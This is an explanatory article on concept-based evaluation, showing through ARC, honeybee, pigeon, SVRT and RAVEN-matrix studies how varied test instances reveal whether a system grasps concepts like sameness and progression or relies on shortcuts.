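# Concept-based evaluation: testing whether a model understands a concept by varying its instances

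## What concept-based evaluation is and how it differs from a fixed test set

Concept-based evaluation tests whether a person, an animal or a computer program understands a general concept such as sameness, progression or being inside something. The tester picks a concept, creates many problems that depend on it but differ in other ways, and checks whether the test-taker can solve them across that range. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long varied their materials in this way. In artificial intelligence, the more common practice is to run a system on a fixed set of questions and report the percentage it answers correctly.

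*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022) describes the method for AI systems in two steps. The evaluator first names the concepts a system should know, then writes a set of questions for each concept that require it in a variety of forms. Each question is an instance of the concept. For example, two squares of different colours, two lines at the same angle and two rows with the same number of dots are all instances of sameness. A variation is a new instance that keeps the concept and deliberately changes something else.

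People's habit of generalising from one success partly motivated concept-based evaluation. Someone who sees a child recognise that two red squares have the same shape will assume that the child could do it with a red square and a blue one, and will usually be right. People make the same assumption about software, where it is much less safe. In Odouard and Mitchell's trial, two programs that did well on a standard set of matrix puzzles did markedly worse on new puzzles about sameness and progression. Mitchell still argues, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

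### What a fixed test set measures

Developers make most machine learning test sets by collecting a large pool of items and setting aside a random part of it. They train the system on the rest, then test it on the part it hasn't seen. Statisticians call such items independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every item comes from the same source and drawing one doesn't affect the next.

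Under those conditions, the share of correct answers on n test items estimates p, the probability that the system correctly answers a new item from the source, D. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). For a system that scores 90%, that is 3 percentage points with 100 items and 0.3 percentage points with 10,000.

Adding test items gives a usefully more precise estimate of p, but p depends on D as much as on the system. If a certain kind of case is rare in D, failing it barely lowers p. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a high average requires only a rule that is roughly right on the inputs where most of the probability lies.

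In concept-based evaluation, the designer deliberately breaks both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. The variations are not identically distributed with the training items, because the designer writes cases that the original source would rarely or never produce. They are also not independent, because they all vary one concept and the designer often alters one item to get the next. The resulting score is an average over cases the designer chose, so it no longer estimates a success rate on any natural population of problems. If the designer doubles the number of hard variations, the average falls even though the system has not changed. The usual formula for the standard error does not apply either. Such a score therefore means little unless it is broken down by kind of variation.

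### A worked example with shape and colour

Suppose the concept is sameness of shape. A test has 100 pairs of pictures, and the solver must answer "same" or "different" for each. The shapes match in 50 pairs and differ in the other 50. Nobody controlled for colour when assembling the pairs, and in 90 of them the colours happen to match when the shapes match and differ when the shapes differ. A solver that compares only the colours scores 90%, and it will score about 90% again on another 100 pairs from the same source.

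The tester now builds a second set that crosses shape and colour evenly, with 25 pairs for every combination.

| Shapes | Colours | Pairs in the first set | Pairs in the crossed set | Score of the colour-only solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 45 | 25 | 100% |
| same | different | 5 | 25 | 0% |
| different | same | 5 | 25 | 0% |
| different | different | 45 | 25 | 100% |

Overall, the colour-only solver drops to 50%. Tossing a coin would give the same total, but it would score about 50% in every row, while this solver gets two rows entirely right and fails the other two. We can therefore identify the solver's rule from the row scores but not from the total.

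Real systems probably use something closer to a mixed strategy. For example, a solver might compare shapes on a random half of the pairs and colours on the other half. It would score 95% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) on the first set, and most readers would attribute the missing five points to noise, but it would score only 75% on the crossed set.

The first set already contained the ten awkward pairs, and anyone who had looked at them separately would have seen the colour-only solver fail every one. But random sampling produces few such pairs, and a tester who has not thought of colour has no reason to look for them. A tester can overlook a shortcut in the crossed set too. If the matching shapes also happen to be closer together on the page than the others, a solver that measures distance will pass all four rows.

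### Shortcuts

A solver that relies on colour in this example is using a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the items tested without using the concept. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small neural network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted category.

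At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would normally choose shape, but nothing in the training data marks it as the right rule, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging. They arrange the possible rules as nested sets. Some rules fit the training items, some of those also fit an i.i.d. test set, and only a few of those, including the intended rule, still work when the data change systematically. An ordinary test set can therefore weed out a system that has only memorised its training items, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule if both work on data from the same source.

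Collecting more data of the same kind seldom helps, because the new data contains the same coincidence that makes the shortcut work. Cows mostly stand on grass, so many of a million new cow photographs will also show grass. A change that defeats one shortcut may leave another intact. For example, randomising the size of the stars and moons defeats the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule.

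### From varied success to understanding

The argument for concept-based evaluation starts from the claim that whoever understands a concept can use it in varied contexts. Odouard and Mitchell borrow their notion of a concept from the psychologist Barsalou, who describes it in *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* (2020) as "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category". On this view, someone who has the concept of pizza can conceive of pizza in endlessly many ways as the occasion demands. Barsalou contrasts this with the many theories that treat a concept as one fixed abstraction, such as a definition or a prototype.

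The premise does not really depend on Barsalou being right in that dispute. Someone who had memorized a definition of "triangle" but could apply it only to red triangles would not seem to have understood it. However, "involves" should mean only that flexible use is necessary for understanding. A sceptic who thinks that understanding also takes conscious experience, for instance, can agree with that and still deny that flexible use is enough.

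The second premise is that shortcuts fail on some of the variations. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on which features the designer varies. A solver that relies on colour, for example, will be caught only if the designer varies colour. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) admit that a few of their puzzles can be solved by a shortcut, such as returning the input unchanged. They rely instead on the whole group of puzzles for a concept, and think it highly unlikely that a program could solve most of a group that way. That seems reasonable as long as the puzzles differ in the features a shortcut would exploit, although nobody can list all of those features in advance.

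If both premises hold, broad success is hard to explain unless the system has the concept. Moskvichev and colleagues call such success "strong evidence" of understanding. It is not proof, because understanding is only the best available explanation for the success, and somebody may later find a better one.

Adding tasks strengthens the evidence that a solver has the concept only to the extent that the tasks differ in ways that affect whether shortcuts work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solver with the concept gets each task right 90% of the time and one that relies on shortcuts gets each right 50% of the time. A single right answer then favours the concept by only 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Ten right answers on ten tasks favour it by 1.8 to the tenth power, about 357 to 1, if the shortcut solver's results on the tasks are independent. If one shortcut works on all ten tasks, ten right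 answers are no stronger evidence than one.

With the same numbers, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one. A solver without the concept goes wrong with probability 0.5 and a solver with it goes wrong with probability 0.1, so a wrong answer counts against the concept by 5 to 1. That ratio depends on the 10%, the rate at which a solver that has the concept goes wrong for some other reason. If the rate rises to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.25 to 1. The pattern of errors also matters. Fifty errors that fill exactly the two rows where colour misleads suggest that the solver is using the colour rule, while five errors scattered over all four rows look like slips.

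### Performance and competence

How much a failure matters therefore depends on what caused it. Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish performance, which is what a system does when tested, from competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. For example, a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge" so that their definition can apply to machines. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions.

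Performance can be better or worse than competence. A student who cheats may do well without knowing the material, and a well-prepared student who panics may do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, almost always worry about good performance without competence and rarely about the reverse. They want researchers to consider, among other causes of failure, test demands unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better English, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The second method often gives better results, and the first also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities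 of smaller language models*, found that more demanding test formats lowered scores in grammar, analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning and word prediction. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

A model may also fail because the tester allowed it too little computation before it had to answer, or because of how it receives the input. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of questions about the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three chunks of text, with no direct access to the letters, so its mistakes resemble poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. The paper proposes that after an isolated failure, we can still credit a system with an ability as long as something else explains the failure better than a lack of that ability does.

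People could use that rule to excuse anything if nobody checked the other explanation, and Firestone's examples show how to check it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. Psychologists suspected that poor hand control was the reason, so they switched to a test that needs only the eyes. Infants then showed knowledge of gravity by staring longer at an object that floats without support. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, which might have been due to the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so a real lack of competence is the more likely explanation. Both cases vary the test, as the shape and colour example does, but here the tester removes a suspected obstacle instead of a suspected aid.

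Researchers disagree about whether to guard first against overestimating a model or underestimating it. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim of the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, and advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain the result. This is a sound default for high scores on a fixed test set, since models can often use shortcuts there. It doesn't cover failures, which are the main concern of Millière and Rathkopf. An unfamiliar method also isn't necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf compare a network that looks up sums in a giant memorised table with one that has learned a general procedure for addition, though not the one people use. Only the second network can solve new sums, so on their view it can add.

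### ARC tasks and core knowledge

Much of the work on concept-based evaluation uses puzzles in the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). An ARC task shows a few solved examples, called demonstrations. Each is a pair of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. In one task, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The solver then gets a new grid, called the test input, and must apply the rule to produce the matching output grid.

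Chollet's original corpus has 1,000 tasks, with an average of 3.3 demonstrations each and usually a single test input. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on a harder successor, describes the same format. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

The solver builds its answer grid from scratch, including choosing the height and width, and only an exact match counts. Chollet allowed three tries at each test input, and later contests allow two. Guessing almost never succeeds, because even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible fillings in ten colours, whereas guessing gets half the answers right in a same-or-different test. But a failure doesn't always mean that the solver missed the rule, since a solver that has grasped it can easily get one cell wrong, which is enough to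 fail.

Chollet wanted the ARC puzzles to depend on as little learned knowledge as possible, so that people and machines could compete on fair terms. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They draw on what the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler call core knowledge, a small stock of basic notions that appear very early in human life. The most important for ARC are objects, number and basic geometry. Objects hold together, persist when partly hidden and affect other objects by touching them. Number means counting and comparing quantities up to about ten. Geometry includes lines, symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet also lists goal-directed action, but says solvers may not strictly need it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her account of a 2025 conference lecture,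 Mitchell notes that psychologists still dispute whether these notions are innate or learned. Testers can use them as concepts either way, because people have them.

A few demonstrations cannot fully determine a rule. *PotARCin* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark in the same format, describes ARC tasks as generally underspecified because another rule may also fit all the demonstrations. Such an unintended rule does not use the concept the designer had in mind. If it produces the same grid as the intended rule on a test input, the score does not show which rule the model used.

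The original ARC is a fixed collection of tasks that are not grouped by concept. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that solving one task about counting is little evidence that a program understands counting in general, because it may have solved that task some other way. Their ConceptARC groups new, easier tasks by sixteen concepts, and *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) has since added 100 tasks for each concept, with ten test inputs per task.

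## Same and different: tests on animals and image networks

Psychologists use transfer tests to find out whether an animal, such as a bee or a pigeon, has a general concept of "same". They train the animal to respond to a relation between certain stimuli, then check whether it responds in the same way to new stimuli. The second step is essential because, as Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) point out in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, an animal can master a matching task with one set of stimuli by learning which combinations bring a reward, without any general notion of sameness.

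### Honeybees in a maze

Martin Giurfa and colleagues ran such a test on honeybees in 2001, and Giurfa reviewed it in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (2021). A bee entered a Y-shaped maze and passed a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc. It then saw two targets, one on each arm, and found sugar water only if it chose the one that matched the sample. One group trained with blue and yellow discs, and another with vertical and horizontal black-and-white stripes. After 60 trials, the experimenters swapped the materials, so the bees trained on colours had to match stripes, and vice versa.

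Cope and colleagues give the bees' average as about 75% correct on both trained and new stimuli, compared with 50% for guessing. A bee that followed the rule on half of its visits and guessed on the rest would score 75%, so the bees' grasp of the rule was probably far from reliable. They also learned the rule more slowly than they learn to connect a single colour or smell with food, which takes only about three trials.

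Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose the target that differed from the sample, and also applied it to new stimuli. In another experiment, bees that had learned to match odours immediately matched colours. Zhang, who co-authored the study, adds in *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee* (2006) that teams in Canberra and Berlin ran the experiments at the same time and got the same results. According to the review *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, nobody has shown transfer of matching between senses even in non-human primates.

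The design rules out several simpler explanations. The experimenters changed the sample during training, so a bee that always preferred blue would often choose wrongly. They also moved the reward at random between the arms, so always turning left or right would not work. A bee could still have memorised two separate rules, "after blue, choose blue" and "after yellow, choose yellow", but neither would help it with stripes. It could not have learned similar rules for stripes during the transfer test, because the experimenters gave no reward there. The switch from odours to colours makes it very unlikely that the bees relied on a physical resemblance between the training and test stimuli.

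Sceptics have suggested that the bees were only showing flower constancy, a bee's tendency to keep visiting one kind of flower while it yields food. Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on the flower giving a reward, and the sample at the entrance never gave one. Flower constancy would also lead a bee away from the correct target when the rule was to choose the one that differed from the sample. These points seem to answer this objection well.

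A harder one comes from Cope and colleagues' model of the mushroom bodies, a part of the bee brain involved in learning. Certain cells there respond up to 50% less strongly when the bee meets the same stimulus again shortly afterwards. The model adds neurons that fire only when this response is strong, so in practice they fire only for a stimulus the bee has not just met. Training then adjusts how far those neurons encourage or discourage an approach. If the model learns to avoid novelty, it chooses the match, and if it learns to approach novelty, it chooses the other target. Either habit works with any stimulus, and the model reproduced the bees' learning rates and their transfer.

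A bee could therefore pass every transfer test described so far with a novelty signal, which marks a stimulus as one it has not just seen. Giurfa welcomes the model as an explanation of how a small brain can support a concept of sameness. One could also call the signal a shortcut, because it would not obviously help a bee compare two things that are both new. The bees' ability to match by number is better evidence for something more general. In that experiment, bees saw a sample with two or three items and had to choose the target with the same number. They succeeded even when the items on the target differed in colour, shape and layout, though they sometimes failed when the sample had four. The correct target did not repeat anything the bee had just seen, so a novelty signal could explain this result only if it responded to number as well as appearance.

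Testers can also show all the stimuli at once. In a later study, bees learned to pick the odd disc out of three, or one of the matching pair, and still did so with new colours. But Giurfa notes that they might have solved this by counting, since there was one odd disc and two matching ones.

### Pigeons and the variability of a display

In the 1990s, Edward Wasserman, Michael Young and colleagues trained pigeons to make one response when a screen showed 16 identical icons and another when it showed 16 different ones. The pigeons transferred this to icons they had not seen before. They may have learned a concept of same and different, but they could also have passed this transfer test by responding to how varied the display was as a whole.

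The usual measure of that variety is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the icons that are of type i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, and sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits. These values stay the same when the test uses new icons, so a bird that responds to entropy will pass the transfer test just as well as one that compares icons.

The researchers separated the two explanations by changing the number of icons. Identical icons have zero entropy however many there are, but the entropy of a display of different icons falls from 4 bits with sixteen icons to 2 bits with four and 1 bit with two. A person using the ordinary concept would call two different icons "different", just as they would sixteen, and should find two easier to check. But as the displays shrank, the pigeons increasingly chose "same" for different icons, while still responding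 correctly to identical ones. We would expect this if they had learned to distinguish low variety from high variety.

Pigeons may still be able to learn sameness in a stricter sense if they are trained differently. In *Concept Learning in Animals*, Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) argue that other animals share several kinds of concept that psychologists have claimed are unique to humans.

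### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

Programs have had trouble with sameness in several formats, including matrix puzzles and the "Same and Different" group of ConceptARC. Much of the research on image networks uses the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which François Fleuret and colleagues introduced in 2011. In each of its 23 problems, the solver must sort pictures into two classes by an unstated rule. The pictures show simple closed curves in black on white. In problem 1, each picture has two shapes, which are identical apart from their position in one class and different in the other. Other problems concern spatial relations, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. A program generates the pictures, so researchers can make as many as they like.

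People solve most of the problems after twenty or fewer examples. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) gave convolutional neural networks a million training pictures for each problem. These networks, then the standard software for recognising images, scan a picture with small filters and combine the results over several layers. Kim and colleagues tried nine designs with two, four or six layers. Even the best network for each problem did worse on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones, and it barely beat chance on some of the same-different problems. Nautilus reported accuracy of up to 75% on pairs of identical or different shapes. The hardest was problem 20, where one shape may be the mirror image of the other across a line midway between them. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) notes that people learned it from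 an average of about six examples.

The spatial problems also used different pictures from the same-different problems, often with a different number of shapes, so the pictures rather than the rules might have caused the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore made a second test that used the same pictures for both kinds of problem. Each picture contained small square patterns of random black and white cells. For the same-different problem, the network had to report whether any two patterns were identical, and for the spatial problem, whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other. They then varied the size and number of the patterns and the size of the picture, and trained a network from scratch on 20 million pictures for each setting.

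The network learned the spatial problem quickly in every run and approached 100% accuracy. On the same-different problem, larger pictures and additional patterns lowered its accuracy, and once the picture was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs never rose above chance. Larger patterns made no difference, even though going from 3-by-3 to 7-by-7 patterns raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 563 trillion. By comparison, widening the picture from 30 to 180 pixels gives a pair of 4-by-4 patterns only about 45 times as many relative positions.

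Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates". Each template subtracts one region of the picture from another, and identical patterns cancel out. A template works for any pattern but only for one relative position, so the network needs more templates as the picture grows. If this is right, the networks' comparisons generalised across shapes but not across positions. The researchers inferred the templates from learning curves and did not look for them inside the networks.

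Kim and colleagues tested one possible cause of the difficulty. They fed each pattern into a separate copy of the network, so that the network no longer had to find the objects itself, and it learned the same-different problem easily. As in Firestone's examples of infants and gravity, removing an obstacle revealed an ability that the original test had hidden. They concluded that networks may need something like attention, working memory or a way to group parts into objects.

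Networks without feedback can learn some same-different tasks, although other researchers took the 2018 results to mean that they could not learn such relations at all. Funke and colleagues discuss that interpretation in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, which succeeded. Deeper networks of this family exceed 99% on problem 1, according to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*. Another team passed 95% on four problems, including problem 20, with networks that had first learned to classify photographs and then trained on 400,000 SVRT pictures.

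*Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a system that solved many of the same-different problems with only 20 training pictures. It needed so few because it first applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into waves. Repeated shapes produce peaks in the strength of certain waves, so the network could detect those peaks instead of finding and comparing two objects. Like the pigeons' use of entropy, this method relies on a property of the whole display that correlates with sameness.

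### New picture styles

All of these SVRT scores came from tests on new pictures made by the same generator as the training pictures. Puebla and Bowers (2022) argued in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* that such scores could not show whether a network had learned the relation. They trained networks on 28,000 pictures from problem 1, then tested them on nine other styles of picture that followed the same rule, with 5,600 pictures in each style.

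They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen "same" picture a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen "different" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff between the two answers, so a network isn't penalised if a new style raises or lowers all its ratings together. On new pictures in the original style, the networks averaged above 0.9. The table shows how the best ResNet-50 version did on the other styles.

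| Picture style | What the "different" pairs contain | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular polygons | Two separately drawn polygons | 0.8 or more |
| Regular polygons | Two separately drawn polygons | 0.8 or more |
| Open outlines | Two separately drawn outlines | 0.8 or more |
| Thicker outlines | Two separately drawn polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Scrambled | A polygon and its own pieces, moved apart | 0.7 to 0.8 |
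| Random line colour | Two separately drawn polygons | 0.7 or less |
| Filled in black | Two separately drawn polygons | 0.7 or less |
| Lines | Two open squares, joined at opposite sides | 0.7 or less |
| Arrows | The same arrow parts, with the heads reversed | 0.7 or less |

The networks did best on the styles that looked most like the training pictures. Changing the colour of the outline, which doesn't affect whether two shapes match, was alone enough to produce a poor score. Much deeper networks showed the same general pattern. A relation network, which compares every pair of locations in the picture, did too, but it scored better on several of the styles.

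A narrow training set might explain the low scores, so Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on nine of the ten styles and tested them on the one left out. Scores improved, but every network still did poorly on the "lines" style. In a later experiment, they trained the networks on all ten styles and tested them on four new ones: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The networks reached an acceptable score, between 0.7 and 0.8, only on the rectangles. The connected squares differed from the "lines" shapes used in training only by one added horizontal stroke.

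### A missing concept or a perceptual limit

Puebla and Bowers conclude that the networks had not learned the abstract relations "same" and "different". Another possible explanation is that the networks could not detect the differences in the new pictures. To address this, the researchers also trained the networks to report whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one. The networks did this almost perfectly in every style, including the four new ones, and Puebla and Bowers take this as evidence that the networks could process the pictures.

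This control shows that the networks could locate the objects, but not that they could distinguish an arrow from the same arrow with its heads reversed. In the original SVRT pictures, the two shapes in a "different" pair are drawn separately and usually look unlike each other, so a rough comparison is enough to tell them apart. In the arrows, lines, scrambled polygons and connected circles, the "different" pairs consist of the same parts in another arrangement. A network that compares shapes only roughly would classify them as the same, and in three of the four new styles, most of the networks' errors were of that kind. A better control would show the network one arrow at a time and test whether it can tell which way the heads point.

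The honeybee experiments avoided much of this problem. Giurfa's bees had to distinguish blue from yellow, or vertical from horizontal stripes, and other bees had learned to tell the same stimuli apart during training. If the bees had failed to transfer, that would have been fairly good evidence that they lacked the rule.

Poor perception of detail can't explain everything, however. The coloured and filled shapes differed from each other as much as the irregular polygons did, yet a network trained only on the original pictures did poorly on them. It had learned a rule tied to the look of black outlines, which seems narrower than sameness, whatever the explanation for the arrows. Separating the two objects for the networks raised the score on the connected squares from poor to excellent, but the networks still did not generalise perfectly to the other styles, so trouble with finding the objects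 was not the only limit.

### Pretrained networks and vision-language models

The conclusion that such networks cannot learn a general same-different relation now looks too strong. Tartaglini and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), took networks pretrained on large collections of images and trained them further on same-different pairs. They compared ResNets with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Both kinds generalised to unseen objects of the sort they had trained on. Some of the transformers also generalised with near-perfect accuracy to quite different kinds of picture. Training on shapes without colour or texture gave the best transfer.

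Pretraining complicates the comparison with earlier networks, because a pretrained network may already have learned useful ways to compare objects. But Puebla and Bowers also used pretrained networks, so pretraining alone can't explain the better result. Animal researchers face a similar difficulty. Giurfa's bees were experienced foragers, and he acknowledges that they may have used representations they had formed in the field. Earlier learning affects claims about how an animal or network acquired the concept more than claims about whether it now has the concept.

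The training method matters too. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that the kinds of convolutional networks that generalise poorly after ordinary training succeed after meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Meta-learning rewards whatever the tasks have in common, whereas training on one picture style also rewards features peculiar to that style. The earlier failures were therefore evidence about a combination of network and training, not about what convolutional networks can represent.

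Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so a tester can ask them about sameness directly. When a model answers wrongly, the tester again has to find out whether it perceived the objects correctly. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) measured some of the perceptual abilities that same-different judgments may draw on, though it did not test those judgments themselves. Four small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families answered questions about 1,000 pictures per task without step-by-step reasoning. They scored 98% to 99.9% on feature binding, which means keeping track of which properties belong to which object. They scored only 72% to 87% on judgments of number, where guessing would give 50%, and 73% to 81% on recognising partly hidden shapes, where guessing would give 25%. A model with these scores could easily fail a same-different question about partly hidden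 shapes because it had misperceived one of them.

The study also used linear readouts, which are simple statistical tests of whether a piece of information is present in a model's internal activity. Testers could use them to help explain why a model failed a same-different judgment. If a readout identifies both shapes correctly but the model still gives the wrong answer, the fault probably lies in how the model compares the shapes or reports the result. If the readout also confuses the shapes, the model more likely failed because it perceived them poorly.

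## Sameness and progression in Raven-style matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven published in the 1930s. Each problem is a grid of panels, usually three by three, with geometric figures in every panel except the empty one at the bottom right. The figures change along the rows or columns according to one or more rules. The test-taker must work out the rules and pick the missing panel from a set of candidates. For example, if each row goes from a triangle to a square to a pentagon, the missing panel is a pentagon. Psychologists use the test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

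Raven drew his problems by hand, and there are too few of them to train a neural network. Researchers therefore write programs that generate similar ones.

### How RAVEN generates problems

Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrices, in 2019. Their generator first chooses one of seven panel layouts: a single figure in the centre, a two-by-two grid of figures, a three-by-three grid, two figures side by side, two figures one above the other, an outer figure enclosing a single figure, or an outer figure enclosing a small grid.

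The generator then assigns rules to the figures' attributes. *What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2024) lists five attributes (number, position, shape, size and colour, which in RAVEN means a shade of grey) and four types of rule. Under "constant", an attribute keeps its value along the row, and under "progression" it rises or falls in steps. Under "arithmetic", the third panel's value is the sum or difference of the first two. Under "distribute three", every row contains the same three values in a different order. A problem combines 6.3 rules on average, according to *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020). People averaged 84% on RAVEN, and guessing among its eight candidate answers gives 12.5%.

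### A flaw in the answer choices

RAVEN's generator made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large grey triangle, the wrong ones might include a small grey triangle, a large black triangle and a large grey square. Most candidates are then large, most are grey and most are triangles. A solver can pick the most common value of each attribute and find the answer without looking at the matrix.

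*Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* (Benny, Pekar and Wolf, 2020) illustrates the flaw with a quiz question about when and where the Declaration of the Rights of Man appeared. The choices are August 1789 in France, November 1789 in France, August 1784 in France, and August 1789 in Italy. Someone who knows no history can still pick the first, because its month, year and country are each the most common among the choices. Adding more wrong answers of this kind makes the right one even easier to spot.

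Researchers can check for this problem by training a network on the candidate answers alone. Benny and colleagues got 80.2% on RAVEN this way with a standard image network, and other teams exceeded 90%. Wu and colleagues ran the same check on CoPINet, one of the leading RAVEN programs at the time. CoPINet scored 91.4% with the matrix and 95.0% without it.

Sheng Hu and colleagues fixed the answer candidates in a version called Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN. Their generator picks three changes to the right answer and applies them in every combination, which gives 2³ = 8 candidates, including the right answer. Each of the three attributes is correct in four candidates and wrong in the other four, so a majority vote ends in a tie. CoPINet's score fell from 91.4% to 46.3% on this version.

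Benny and colleagues made another version, RAVEN-FAIR, by adding candidate answers one at a time. Each new candidate differs in one attribute from a candidate already in the set, which may itself be wrong. A network given only these candidates scored 17.2%.

New matrices about sameness would not have exposed the original flaw if the tester had made the wrong candidates the same way, because a majority vote would have solved the new matrices too. A tester who uses multiple choice therefore has to vary the candidates as well as the problems.

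### The 2022 experiment

Odouard and Mitchell tested two programs that could not exploit the flaw, the Multi-scale Relation Network (MRNet) by Benny and colleagues and the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) by Wu and colleagues. Both programs put one candidate at a time into the empty panel and score the completed matrix. They never compare candidates, so they cannot take a majority vote. When Wu and colleagues hid the matrix, SCL scored 12.2%, no better than guessing. Odouard and Mitchell could therefore train and test both programs on the original RAVEN.

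MRNet analyses the panels at three resolutions and looks for patterns that recur across rows or columns. SCL has separate parts for objects, attributes and relations, and it applies the same relation networks to every attribute. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a network that has to detect progression in size, shape and colour would learn progression in general rather than something narrower, such as "color getting darker".

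They had some evidence for this. They made nine versions of the repaired dataset. Each version excluded one pairing of a rule and an attribute, such as progression in colour, from the training problems and included it in every test problem. SCL averaged 90.0% on the unseen pairings, compared with 34.7% for CoPINet. SCL had therefore already passed one test of varied instances before Odouard and Mitchell tested it.

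Odouard and Mitchell trained both programs on 30,000 RAVEN problems in five layouts, leaving out the two that split a panel into halves. They tested the programs on 10,000 other RAVEN problems in the same layouts, then on 210 sameness problems and 80 progression problems, all handmade. In a sameness problem, at least one attribute stays constant along each row, and in a progression problem at least one increases or decreases. The handmade problems used RAVEN's five attributes and several others, including a figure's angle and whether it lies inside another figure.

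| Program | RAVEN test set | Sameness variations | Progression variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Both programs stayed far above chance, but their scores fell by 21 to 29 percentage points. If we treat the problems as independent, the margin of error is about 7 points for the sameness scores and 11 for the progression scores, so luck cannot explain the drops. SCL did slightly better on progression than on sameness, but that difference could easily be luck.

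### Problems the programs passed and failed

Odouard and Mitchell describe four problems for each concept.

| Concept | Relation in the problem | MRNet | SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness | Every attribute stays constant along the row | Right | Right |
| Sameness | Colour stays constant | Right | Right |
| Sameness | Number and shape stay constant | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sameness | In each panel, the inner and outer figures have the same shape | Wrong | Wrong |
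| Progression | The figure gains sides along the row | Right | Right |
| Progression | The same, with several figures in different positions | Wrong | Right |
| Progression | The outer figure changes size in steps | Right | Right |
| Progression | The number of figures changes in steps | Wrong | Wrong |

The fourth sameness problem differs most from the training data. RAVEN's rules concern changes from one panel to the next, so training never required the programs to compare two figures in the same panel. A person would probably see quickly that the shapes match, but the programs had not been trained to treat such a match as relevant.

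Novelty is a weaker explanation for failure on the last progression problem, because RAVEN includes progressions in number in its grid layouts and both programs had trained on those layouts. Both programs also failed when number and shape stayed constant, though these are ordinary RAVEN attributes. However, these are single problems, and a program may miss one for many reasons.

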